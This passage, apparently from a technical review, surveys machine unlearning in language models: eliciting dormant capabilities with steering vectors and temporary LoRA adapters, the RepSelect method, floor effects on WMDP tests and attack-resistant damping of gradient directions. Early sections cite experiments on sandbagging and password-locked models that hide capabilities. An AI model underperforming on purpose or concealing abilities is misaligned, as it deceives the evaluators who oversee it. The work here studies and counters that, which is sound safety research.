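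Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, replace the honest reference with correct answers. They take $k$ multiple-choice questions and look for one vector $x$ that, when they add it to the activations at a chosen layer, makes the right letter win on all of them. They build up $x$ gradually, at each point solving

$$J(x)\,\dot{x}=\Delta\gamma$$

Here $\Delta\gamma$ is the desired change in the scores of the answer letters, $J(x)$ describes how those scores respond to small changes in $x$, and $\dot{x}$ is the direction of the next move. Many directions satisfy the equation. The most successful version solves it approximately, using only the five directions with the strongest effect on the scores, on the theory that weaker ones fit the particular questions and do not carry over to new ones.

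With 40 labelled questions, this method raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85% across six locked models. A LoRA adapter reached 88%, and the models reached 92% when answering honestly. The direction the method found was almost at right angles to the honest one, so it may produce the right answers in a different way, without undoing the lock.

Niyigaba and colleagues identified the attention heads whose coordination with their group fell most under sandbagging, and set the output of those heads to zero at the last token of the prompt. When Mistral-24B was instructed to underperform, this raised its MMLU accuracy from 24% to 53%. In honest use, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points on any of the four models they tested. For models trained to hide capabilities behind a password, they wrote the first words of the answer instead of using the password, and treated the result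 as a rough approximation of honest behaviour.

They then trained small adjustments to the same heads on correct answers. With four demonstrations, this brought Mistral-24B to 71%, compared with 68% for full fine-tuning and 65% for a LoRA adapter. Fine-tuning was also unstable. With Qwen3-32B on school science questions, full fine-tuning averaged 77% over five runs with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs must have failed badly. The head adjustments averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 3 points. With sixteen demonstrations, full fine-tuning matched the head adjustments on that test and slightly outperformed them on MMLU.

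Fine-tuning did worst on two password-locked Mistral models from the Elicitation Game. LoRA adapters reached 39% and 21%, and full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18%, while the head adjustments reached about 52% on both. Writing the first words of the answer for the model did about as well or better. The poor fine-tuning results are hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery that Le and colleagues got from fine-tuning similar models. Too little training data may partly explain the difference, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions.

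The general claim that steering cannot elicit hidden capabilities no longer holds, at least for multiple-choice questions and ordinary password locks. Le and colleagues say only that they overturn it there and narrow it for code. The finding that additive steering fails still stands, and their account of the lock as a switch helps explain it. The same three researchers wrote all the grafting and Activation Flow papers, and mostly used locks they had built themselves. Nobody has yet shown that these edits work on a capability that became dormant through ordinary training or a failed attempt at unlearning.

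### Choosing a tool to use before unlearning

Fine-tuning suits unlearning mainly because the forget set already supplies the training material. Grafting would require a record of the model using a capability it normally doesn't show. Fine-tuning also works on whole passages of text and code, while most of the evidence for steering comes from multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning is a reasonable fallback when good examples are unavailable but the model occasionally succeeds.

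A LoRA adapter keeps these advantages and leaves the original weights in place, whereas full fine-tuning mixes the changes that bring out the capability into the same weights the researcher wants to edit. In the Activation Flow experiments, an adapter with about ten million parameters brought a seven-billion-parameter model within 4 points of honest accuracy.

Oak shows that an adapter's training material should cover the capability in question, because training on a related skill may leave it hidden. Fine-tuning on a few examples can also succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the researcher should score the model on held-out questions with the adapter active before computing any unlearning update. If the score has not risen, the adapter may not have brought out any hidden capability for the update to target.

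The fine-tuning experiments above trained on mostly correct answers to tasks, whereas RepSelect trains its temporary adapter for a single pass over the forget set, which for biology consists of short hazardous texts. Learning to predict such texts may bring out the knowledge behind them as well as training on answers does, but none of these experiments tested this.

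## What goes wrong when unlearning starts without elicitation?

Skipping elicitation can cause two separate problems. The update can miss the weights behind a dormant capability and change others instead, and the test can fail to show how much capability the model had or how much it lost. Better measurement would reveal that the update had missed its target but would not correct it.

### The dormant-circuit hypothesis

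Unlearning methods usually rely on backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how much a small change to each weight would change the loss. These values make up the gradient. In the simplest kind of training, each weight changes in proportion to its own gradient, so a weight with a gradient of zero doesn't change.

In the MUDMAN paper, Sondej and colleagues suspect that unlearning stalls because naive unlearning quickly makes a harmful circuit (the neurons and weights that together produce a behaviour) dormant, and backpropagation then cannot locate the circuit to erase the rest of it. They proposed this to explain why it helped to compute the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that they kept training on the forget set. They call this explanation a hypothesis in both the paper and a progress report on the same work, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress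 Report]*.

In RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues make a related claim about capabilities that are dormant before unlearning begins. They write that if a model produces no dangerous representations (patterns of activation) on a given text, the update may target benign ones instead.

The loss function helps explain why the update would not disappear. Gradient ascent lowers the model's raw score for the correct token, and the gradient on that score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. At $p=0.01$ the gradient is 0.99, close to its maximum, so the method pushes hard even when the model shows little sign of the capability. If the dormant weights receive none of that push, it all goes to active weights, such as those for grammar or ordinary biology.

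### One neuron, with and without elicitation

Suppose a single neuron promotes a hazardous answer by the amount

$$y = v\cdot\mathrm{relu}(z),\qquad \mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the input to the neuron and $v$ is the weight on its output. Suppose the unlearning objective is to lower $y$. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $v$ is $\mathrm{relu}(z)$. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $v$ when $z$ is positive and zero when $z$ is negative.

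When $v=1.5$ and $z=-2$, the output and both gradients are zero, so an unlearning step of any size changes nothing. If a jailbreak or fine-tuning later raises $z$ to 2, the neuron outputs $1.5\times2=3.0$.

Now suppose elicitation raises $z$ to 2 while the researcher computes the update. The gradient on $v$ is 2, and a step of size 0.5 reduces $v$ to $1.5-0.5\times2=0.5$. After elicitation ends, the neuron is inactive again, but reactivating it to $z=2$ yields only 1.0.

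| | $v$ after unlearning | Output at $z=-2$ | Output at $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without elicitation | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| With elicitation | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The example also shows how unlearning might create a dormant circuit. Suppose the neuron starts active at $z=2$ and the method adjusts only $z$. The gradient on $z$ is 1.5, so with a step size of 0.5, each step lowers $z$ by 0.75, to 1.25, then 0.5, then −0.25. The output is then zero and unlearning stops, with $v$ still at 1.5.

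The MUDMAN paper also treats inactivity as a protection. Sondej and colleagues got their best results by changing the weights that determine $z$. They think this probably works because backpropagation cannot update an inactive neuron during relearning either. That seems to conflict with the hypothesis, since relearning usually restores a hidden capability at once. A possible explanation is that $z$ also depends on earlier layers, which still receive gradients through other, active neurons. Changes in those layers may happen to push $z$ above zero. Relearning would then raise $z$ further and strengthen $v$, while unlearning would mostly push $z$ back down and leave $v$ almost unchanged.

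### Smooth activation functions

Relu activations can be exactly zero in practice. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons that get stuck in the negative region during ordinary training and stop learning. In some of the paper's relu models, more than 90% of activations were zero on average.

But modern language models mostly use smooth functions instead. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that these models have many activations near zero but none strictly at zero. A common choice is SiLU, defined as

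$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used design, found in Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral, multiplies this function's output by a second number computed from the same input.

If the one-neuron example uses SiLU instead of relu, the gradient on $v$ is about −0.24 at $z=-2$, compared with 1.76 at $z=2$. It is about 14% as large and has the opposite sign, so the same step of 0.5 raises $v$ from 1.5 to 1.62. Reactivating the neuron later then yields 2.85, compared with 2.64 without unlearning. With elicitation, the step lowers $v$ to 0.62, and reactivation yields 1.09.

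So a smooth function weakens the claim that dormant weights receive no update, but the update may still go the wrong way. Larger steps would not correct its direction. Some training algorithms, including the AdamW optimiser that Sondej and colleagues used for the standard methods in RepSelect, enlarge the updates of weights with small gradients, which could move $v$ in the wrong direction faster. All this assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed, which it does not in a real model.

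Sondej and colleagues saw gradients become much smaller and progress slow down late in unlearning, so they rescaled each update to a constant overall size. Dormancy would shrink the gradients, but other causes could too. Rescaling also doesn't change how the update is divided between dormant and active weights.

### Hidden circuits are often partly active

The example also assumes that the neuron is firmly off, but the shifts Yang and colleagues measured after DPO were often slight. The average shift ranged from 0.66% for most neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 16.71% in Mistral-7B. Between 52% and 58% of neurons came to contribute less to toxicity, and the rest more. A circuit altered this way would still receive substantial gradients.

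Unlearning methods also feed the model the forget set and measure the probability it gives to each next token, rather than relying on it to generate dangerous text. A circuit that never affects the model's answers in conversation may therefore still respond to the forget set. In the RepSelect experiments, the average loss on sycophantic replies was 2.05 before elicitation and 1.33 with the adapter active. For a typical token, this is a rise in probability from about 13% to 26%. Much of any reply is ordinary English, so these figures are weak evidence about the flattery itself, but the model clearly gave sycophantic replies some probability before elicitation.

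Unlearning can also leave much of the processing in a model's earlier layers intact. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end.

### Other explanations for a badly aimed update

Hidden knowledge may even be fully active. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the neurons carrying a fact stay intact while others learn to suppress it. In the one-neuron example, an added second neuron would contribute −3.0 while the first still contributed 3.0. The total would be zero, but the gradient on $v$ would still be 2.

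To test this, the researchers removed facts about celebrities from small Llama and Qwen models. They estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. Unlearning had generally increased the influence against the correct answers by more than it had reduced the influence in favour of them. The researchers made unlearning harder to reverse, without elicitation, by penalising this increase. After they retrained the Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the others was 15%, compared with 48% for gradient difference, the method they had modified.

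An unlearning update can also miss its target when the knowledge isn't hidden. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and found that it also unlearned Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. An update can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact or by removing what the model has learned about the meaning of "capital". Sondej and Yang consider such overly general targets the fundamental cause of unlearning failure, and their explanation doesn't require the knowledge to be dormant.

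The RepSelect measurements don't distinguish between these explanations either. With the adapter active, only about half of the gradient's 50 main directions overlapped with those of the unelicited model, while changing only the adapter's random seed kept the overlap at 90% or more. Elicitation therefore changes the directions of the update. But this change was as large for hazardous biology as for sycophancy, even though leaving out the adapter did not make unlearning less durable for hazardous biology.

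### What would confirm the hypothesis?

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest existing test. They used DPO and gradient difference to unlearn ten well-known concepts from each of two seven-billion-parameter models, then restored parts of the original models. They scored recovery from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete return to the original outputs). Restoring the output weights, which correspond to $v$, scored below 0.001. Restoring the activation strengths, which correspond to $\mathrm{relu}(z)$, in just the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more.

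This fits the one-neuron example well, since the stored weights survived while the activations changed. But Hong and colleagues did not show that the activations had become too small for backpropagation to reach the weights behind them.

A password-locked model would allow a more direct test, and a commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* asked for unlearning experiments on such models.

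The experimenters would first identify the neurons that carry the locked skill and measure the gradients on their output weights, using the same forget set with and without the password. If the hypothesis is right, the gradients without the password will be very small or point the wrong way. The experimenters would then run unlearning on three copies of the model under the same limit on disruption, one with the password in the prompts, one without it, and one with an irrelevant string in its place.

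Finally, they would restore the activation strengths the original model had when given the password. If the hypothesis is right, this should bring back most of the skill in the second and third copies but much less in the first, where the output weights have changed. If the skill returns equally in all three, dormancy did not protect it. Repeating the test on capabilities that safety training had suppressed would show whether the result depends on the artificial lock.

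One result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. When Sondej and colleagues tried to unlearn cruelty, computing the gradient on a retrained copy of the model did not help at all, even though one would expect reactivation to matter most for a suppressed tendency. They found this puzzling and suggested that cruel tendencies may be shallower than skills and knowledge.

### The floor effect

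The measurement failure does not depend on any of this. A test has a floor effect when scores are already so close to the lowest level it can register that they have little room to fall. Here, that level is the 25% from guessing.

The following scores are invented:

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Loss of the margin above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompting | 27% | 26% | 1 of 2 points |
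| After elicitation | 60% | 55% | 5 of 35 points |

Someone who saw only the default scores would conclude that the original model had almost no knowledge of the subject and that the unlearned model has even less. They might decide that the model is safe to release, or that it never needed unlearning. The elicited scores show that the original model had a good deal of knowledge and that most of it remained after unlearning. If we assume that the elicited model uses all its knowledge and guesses on the remaining questions, it had the knowledge to answer about 47% of the questions before unlearning and 40% afterwards.

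The default scores would also be a poor basis for comparing methods. A much better method might bring the elicited score down to 30%, but its default score could hardly fall below 25%, one point less than in the table. That difference would be too small to distinguish from noise, because the biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, and a score near 26% on a test of that length has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

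Sondej and colleagues found that two of the three models they considered for their WMDP experiments scored no better than guessing, so they used only Llama-3.2-1B, which scored about 45%. The other two were very small and may well have lacked the knowledge, but their default scores were not enough to establish that.

Sondej and Yang point out that the probability of generating the harmful answer may keep falling after accuracy levels off at chance, so tracking that probability can reveal progress that accuracy misses. But even if the probability is low under default prompting, the model may still have a dormant capability.

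The floor can also affect which questions researchers study. Sondej and Yang dropped every question on which their model did worse than chance, reasoning that it makes sense to unlearn only knowledge the model has. This cut the biology set from 189 questions to 144 and the cybersecurity set from 298 to 203. The rule is sensible for knowledge that appears without elicitation, but it would also drop questions the model could answer only after elicitation. Screening after elicitation would keep them.

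## How does a temporary adapter guide unlearning?

In the one-neuron example, elicitation raised the neuron's input from −2 to 2, which let the unlearning step shrink the weight on its output. RepSelect tries to do the same across a whole model, using a temporary LoRA adapter for elicitation. It then damps the strongest directions in the resulting unlearning update. The adapter is meant to aim the update at the capability, and the damping is meant to protect harmless abilities and make the update hard to reverse. A researcher could use either technique without the other.

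### What a LoRA adapter adds to a model

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept such a matrix $W$ frozen and trained a correction alongside it, so that an input $x$ produces the output

$$h = Wx + s\,BAx$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $A$ is an $r\times n$ matrix and $B$ is $m\times r$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. The scaling constant $s$ is fixed. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those into a correction to the output.

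A small rank keeps the number of trainable values low. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the adapter for one matrix has $r(m+n)$ of them, compared with $mn$ in the matrix itself. The MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the RepSelect experiments, measure 4,096 by 14,336. At rank 8, the adapter for one of them has

$$8\times(4{,}096+14{,}336)=147{,}456$$

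trainable values, and the matrix has about 58.7 million. RepSelect puts an adapter on all three MLP matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which comes to about 14 million trainable values beside 5.6 billion frozen ones.

$BA$ can change the output in at most $r$ independent directions, which is enough for many tasks. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3's attention matrices to turn questions into database queries, the model scored 74.1% at rank 1 and 73.9% at rank 64. They don't expect a small rank to work for every task, and give the example of one in a language the model did not see in pretraining. Elicitation is an easier task for an adapter if the capability is already in the weights.

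Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter changes nothing at first. RepSelect's adapters use Hugging Face's PEFT library. The *PEFT documentation* distinguishes removing an adapter from merging it, which permanently adds the correction to $W$. RepSelect never merges its adapter.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much of one of GPT-3's attention matrices lay in the directions that a rank-4 adapter changed. That part of the matrix had a size of 0.32, compared with 61.95 for the whole matrix and 0.02 for the part in random directions. The adapter's correction had a size of 6.91, more than twenty times what was already there. They suggest that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise, which is close to what elicitation needs. The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one layer and from ordinary tasks, and at rank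 64 the correction is only about twice the size of what was already there.

### From the adapter to the update

For each token $t$ in a text, let $a_t$ be the input to a weight matrix and $g_t$ the gradient that backpropagation delivers at its output. The gradient for the matrix is the sum

$$G=\sum_t g_t\,a_t^{\top}$$

The adapter's matrices don't appear in this formula, but they affect both quantities in it. Adapters in earlier layers change the activations $a_t$, and the adapted model's predictions change the backpropagated $g_t$. In the one-neuron example, the adapter would raise $z$ while backpropagation computed the gradient on $v$.

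Sondej and colleagues carry out RepSelect in five steps:

| Step | Original weights | Adapter | What comes out of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elicit | Frozen | Trains for one epoch (a single pass) on the forget set | A model that predicts the hazardous text better |
| 2. Accumulate | Still unchanged, while their gradients add up | Active, but no longer training | A gradient $G$ for each MLP matrix |
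| 3. Unload | Unchanged | Thrown away | The original model, with $G$ stored separately |
| 4. Damp | Unchanged | Absent | A filtered gradient, without most of its leading part |
| 5. Update | Change once | Absent | The unlearned model |

The first two steps both use the texts in the forget set. In step 1, ordinary gradient descent lowers the adapter's loss on them. In step 2, the researchers compute which changes to the original weights would raise this loss, by putting a minus sign in front of it. GPT-4.1 wrote the biology texts as short sentences, and one epoch trains the adapter on three different wordings of each hazardous fact.

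The researchers compute this update without the retain set, which supplies half of the loss in the basic objective. They use harmless text only to choose the update's size, limiting the KL divergence on Wikipedia passages to 0.01. KL divergence measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. Because the filtered gradient is fixed before this step, they can store it and try it at several strengths without repeating the earlier work.

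Sondej and colleagues settled on a single update for RepSelect after finding that longer runs unlearned more before an attack but resisted the attack less well. Their June 2025 progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, supports this choice. In one experiment, they located the unwanted circuit once and kept unlearning it. Early on, this worked about as well as repeatedly retraining an adversarial copy of the model, but later the located circuit seemed to be out of date, a problem RepSelect avoids by stopping after one update.

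The same progress report lists LoRA adversaries among the methods that had failed. In those experiments, an adapter replaced the adversarial copy inside a long loop of alternating updates. RepSelect instead trains its adapter once, before a single update, and adds a much stronger filter, so the earlier failure is weak evidence about RepSelect.

$G$ describes how the model with the adapter would respond to a change in $W$, but the researchers apply that change to the model without it. This works only if roughly the same weights support the capability in both cases. A larger adapter correction would presumably bring out more of the capability but also make that assumption less likely to hold.

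### Damping the leading directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

$$G=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction among the inputs to the weight matrix, $u_i$ is a direction among its outputs, and the singular value $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the forget set's gradients combine the two. $\lambda_i$ is large when many tokens push the weights the same way.

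RepSelect finds the $k$ strongest patterns, by default 512, and damps each one according to its strength. On the input side the formula is

$$a' = a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ singular values. Suppose that one direction has a singular value of 10 and the minimum is 1. The bracket equals 0.9, so the formula removes nine tenths of the activation along that direction, and a component of 5 shrinks to 0.5. For the direction whose singular value is 1, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Directions outside the top $k$ also stay as they were.

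The same operation follows on the output side, using the $u_i$. Sondej and colleagues apply both to the rows and columns of the stored gradient, which gives the same result as damping every activation separately and spares them from intervening while the model runs. An invented gradient with $k=4$ shows the combined effect:

| Strength of the pattern in $G$ | After damping one side | After damping both sides |
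|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (outside the top four) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Damping one side evens out the strengths of the leading patterns, while damping both reverses their order, so the pattern that dominated the gradient becomes the weakest of the five.

RepSelect's predecessor, CIR, had no adapter and used a blunter filter. Sondej and Yang completely removed the average activation and the 24 strongest input directions, did the same with 36 directions on the output side, and recomputed these directions after every epoch. RepSelect reduces many more directions but removes none of them completely.

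Both methods filter directions because filtering individual weights lets too much damage through. MUDMAN had filtered individual weights, blocking any change whose sign disagreed with the gradient on the retain set. Sondej and Yang mapped the side effects of unlearning that Paris is the capital of France, and found that the damage to the fact about Madrid ran along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. This pattern is expected because the gradient is made of products $g_t a_t^{\top}$, so a shared input feature affects an entire column. Masking whole rows and columns cut the ratio of unwanted to wanted forgetting from 33% to 5%. Such masking is still crude because one entry of an activation usually helps represent several concepts, whereas the SVD directions need not line up with single entries.

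### Why the strongest directions are the wrong ones to change

Hazardous sentences about biology share many features with other sentences about biology and with English in general. These shared features recur across many tokens, so they dominate the sum that makes up $G$. When Sondej and colleagues translated the leading activation directions for the biology forget set into the words those directions promote, they found "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", as well as "the", "a" and "in".

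They then measured how much of the variation in other texts' activations falls along those directions. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the ten leading directions accounted for 18.6% of the variation on the forget set, 18.5% on harmless biology and 16.7% on Wikipedia text. In a later layer, the figures were 27.7%, 14.7% and 11.5%. The later directions were more characteristic of the forget set but still accounted for a good deal of the variation in the other texts.

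In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten leading directions each held about 0.45% of the variation on harmless biology text on average, while those ranked from about 300 to 400 each held less than 0.04%. A change along a leading direction would therefore disturb the model's handling of harmless text far more than a change of the same size along one of the lower-ranked directions.

Fine-tuning the model on similar text uses the same gradient formula, and the same common features dominate the gradients. To measure this, Sondej and colleagues simulated an attack by training the model on the forget set for 50 steps. They then calculated how much of each weight change within the leading few hundred activation directions fell in the top 50.

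| Model, biology | Attacker and standard unlearning methods | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33–41% | About 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50–62% | About 4% |

A change spread evenly over 400 directions would put 12.5% in the top 50. The standard methods therefore concentrate on the directions the attacker also changes most, while RepSelect largely avoids them. The contrast is weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, where the attacker's share ranged from 16.5% to 26.6% across four layers and RepSelect's from 7.7% to 10.4%.

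These figures are based on activation directions, whereas RepSelect damps weight-gradient directions. The two sets of top 50 directions overlap by 65%. Repeating the analysis with the gradient directions gave 32% for the attacker and 8% for RepSelect, so the choice of directions makes little difference.

Sondej and Yang had already argued that this overlap is why unlearning can be reversed. An update that damages a shared representation lowers the score on hazardous questions, but the attacker's training data also involve that representation, so a little training repairs it. They ran 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack restored accuracy to no higher than its level at the point during unlearning when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting achieved before that point survived the attack, but later forgetting, which occurred while the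 model was also losing general ability, was reversible.

RepSelect comes with a short proof of how far an attacker's changes can overlap with those of unlearning. Assume that unlearning changes nothing along the top $k$ input directions, and that the attacker's total change is proportional to $G$. The fraction of the attacker's change, measured by squared size, that can touch the unlearned part is then

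$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

For the five invented strengths above and $k=4$, this is $0.25/121.25$, or about 0.2%. An attacker has more to work with in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the leading 400 activation directions held only about 65% of the variation on the forget set, so about 35% lies in weaker directions. The assumptions also favor the defender, since damping leaves part of the top directions in place and the attacker starts from a model that unlearning has already changed.

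Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, reach a similar view using a different method. They note that a weight's gradient contains the activation of its input as a factor. If that input is active on forgotten content but inactive on harmless text, an attacker who trains only on harmless text cannot change the weight. The protection weakens once the attacker has some of the forgotten material, because that material activates the input.

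They tested the idea by deleting weights whose inputs were much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. The model was Llama-3.2-1B, which had learned facts about invented authors. After the deletion, it scored 0.055 on a measure of how much forgotten text it could still reproduce. The score rose to 0.079 after retraining on harmless data and to 0.104 when the attacker also had forget data. For RMU, the three scores were 0.105, 0.412 and 0.742. However, the deletion reduced general ability far more than RMU did, and facts recently trained into a model may be easier to remove permanently than facts from pretraining.

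### Are the remaining directions specific to the hazard?

Sondej and colleagues' measurements don't fully support their description of the weaker directions as specific to the forget set. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten leading directions' share of the variation was 4.3 times as large on the forget set as on harmless biology. For the directions ranked from about 300 to 400, the ratio was only 1.4. The leading directions therefore distinguish the forget set from harmless text better than the weaker ones do. Chen and colleagues choose their targets by a similar ratio, but apply it to single inputs rather than directions.

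The example sentences also mix specialised and textbook knowledge. In Llama-3.2-3B, the weak direction that Sondej and colleagues chose to display responded most to sentences about a genetic technique for one strain of rotavirus. In Qwen3-8B, the direction with the same rank responded to the textbook facts that Lassa virus causes Lassa fever and that a bacterium causes whooping cough.

A better argument for damping is that harmless text varies little along the weaker directions, so a researcher can make a large change there before reaching the disruption limit. Many small contributions to forgetting then add up. Sondej and colleagues tested this by confining the update to one band of directions at a time. Weaker bands generally produced more forgetting within the same limit and left less for the attacker to recover. For abusive responses in Qwen3.5-9B, the stronger bands produced more forgetting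 before the attack, but the attack undid more of their effect.

The version of RepSelect that they now recommend follows this reasoning more closely. It takes the SVD from the gradient on the retain set and divides by the squares of the singular values. A direction with a singular value of 10, against a minimum of 1, then keeps a hundredth of its strength on each side instead of a tenth. They derive this from the update that raises the forget loss most for a given effect on the retain set:

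$$\Delta W\;\propto\;\Sigma_g^{-1}\,G\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how activations and output gradients vary on harmless text. Dividing by them shrinks the update wherever that variation is large, and the squared singular values approximate it.

With this squared damping, directions from the retain set worked better than directions from the forget set on facts about real people, sycophancy and abusive responses in all three models. For example, on facts about people in Qwen3.5-9B, the removed answers had an average probability of 23.8% after the attack with retain-set directions, compared with 37.5% with forget-set directions. On the hazardous-knowledge sets, the results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

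### How much the adapter's recipe matters

To test how sensitive the method is to adapter settings, Sondej and colleagues varied the adapter recipe on Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the forget loss with the adapter active and how the gradient's top 50 input directions changed. Below, "original" is the overlap of these directions with those found without an adapter, and "default" is their overlap with those from the standard recipe of rank 8 and one epoch.

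| Recipe | Loss, WMDP-Bio | Loss, sycophancy | Original, WMDP-Bio | Original, sycophancy | Default, WMDP-Bio | Default, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 3.42 | 2.05 | – | – | – | – |
| Default | 2.64 | 1.33 | 49% | 51% | – | – |
| Different random seed | 2.63 | 1.33 | 47% | 50% | 90% | 93% |
| Rank 2 | 2.63 | 1.34 | 48% | 49% | 92% | 88% |
| Rank 32 | 2.62 | 1.31 | 47% | 49% | 89% | 91% |
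| A third of the learning rate | 2.69 | 1.40 | 48% | 52% | 81% | 83% |
| Three times the learning rate | 11.82 | 7.30 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Two epochs | 2.55 | 1.25 | 46% | 47% | 87% | 88% |
| Four epochs | 2.43 | 1.17 | 44% | 44% | 77% | 78% |

Elicitation replaces about half of the leading subspace under every recipe that trains properly. The adapter's rank hardly matters, since changing it from 8 to 2 or 32 moves the directions about as much as changing the random seed does. Longer training keeps lowering the loss and slowly moves the directions away from the default.

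The learning rate is the setting that can ruin the result. At three times the default, training diverges and the biology loss reaches 11.82, about what a model would get by guessing uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens. The top 50 directions then have almost nothing in common with those of any working recipe. A researcher can spot this failure immediately from the loss, before changing the original weights.

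The falls in loss are weaker evidence of elicitation. On biology, the average probability per token rises from about 3% to 7%, but this is measured on the same texts the adapter has just trained on. Some of the improvement may come from learning the style of GPT-4.1's short sentences, or facts that the model did not know. The subspace is stable in that different adapters find much the same directions, but this doesn't show that those directions belong to the dangerous capability.

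### Separating the adapter's effect from the damping's

Little of RepSelect's update falls in the leading directions because of the damping, and the adapter barely changes this. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, 10.4% of the update fell in the top 50 directions with the adapter and 9.9% without it, and the differences in the other three layers were equally small. Between 13% and 16% of the adapter's weight changes fell in those directions, a larger share than for RepSelect's update but smaller than for the attacker's.

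The damping also works without the adapter. When Sondej and colleagues compared kinds of damping with the adapter switched off, nearly all of them beat an undamped update, which failed to unlearn within the disruption limit. So a good result for RepSelect as a whole is weak evidence that eliciting first helps. Measuring the effect of eliciting first requires comparing RepSelect with and without the adapter.

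In the version used for the main experiments, the gradient computed with the adapter active supplies both the update and the list of directions to damp, so elicitation changes what the filter removes as well as what it lets through. The recommended version takes that list from the retain set, which should separate elicitation from filtering more cleanly. But Sondej and colleagues report results for this version only with the adapter switched off.

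## What can take the place of a temporary adapter?

RepSelect trains an adapter once, computes one update while it is active, and then discards it. Other methods bring out the capability by fine-tuning a copy of the model, by adding small vectors to its activations, or by shifting its weights for a single step. Others train a harmful adapter and subtract it from the weights, which is similar to RepSelect but can change different weights.

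### Simulating the attacker during training

Meta-learning trains a model for how it will perform after further training, usually so that it will pick up new tasks quickly. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, reversed the aim. They wanted a model that would stay bad at a harmful task even after an attacker had fine-tuned it. In each round, an inner loop fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps, and an outer loop then changes the starting weights $\theta$:

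$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell_d(\theta)-\frac1K\sum_{k}\ell_h(\theta_k)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\theta_k$ denotes the weights after $k$ steps of the simulated attack, $\ell_d$ is the loss on a task the model should keep, and $\ell_h$ is the loss on the harmful task. The update makes $\ell_h$ high throughout the simulated attack.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model had to identify each person's profession but not their gender. With 16 inner steps, an attacker who fine-tuned the model for up to 1,000 steps identified gender about as well as one who started from random weights. Without the inner loop, the method had no apparent effect on what the attacker could recover.

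Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to an eight-billion-parameter model. Their method, TAR, starts with an ordinary unlearning step that pushes activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. It then minimises

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

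where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low when that model still fails on hazardous text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ protects harmless abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance.

Working out exactly how the starting weights affect the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. RepSelect makes the same approximation when it applies a gradient computed with the adapter to a model without it.

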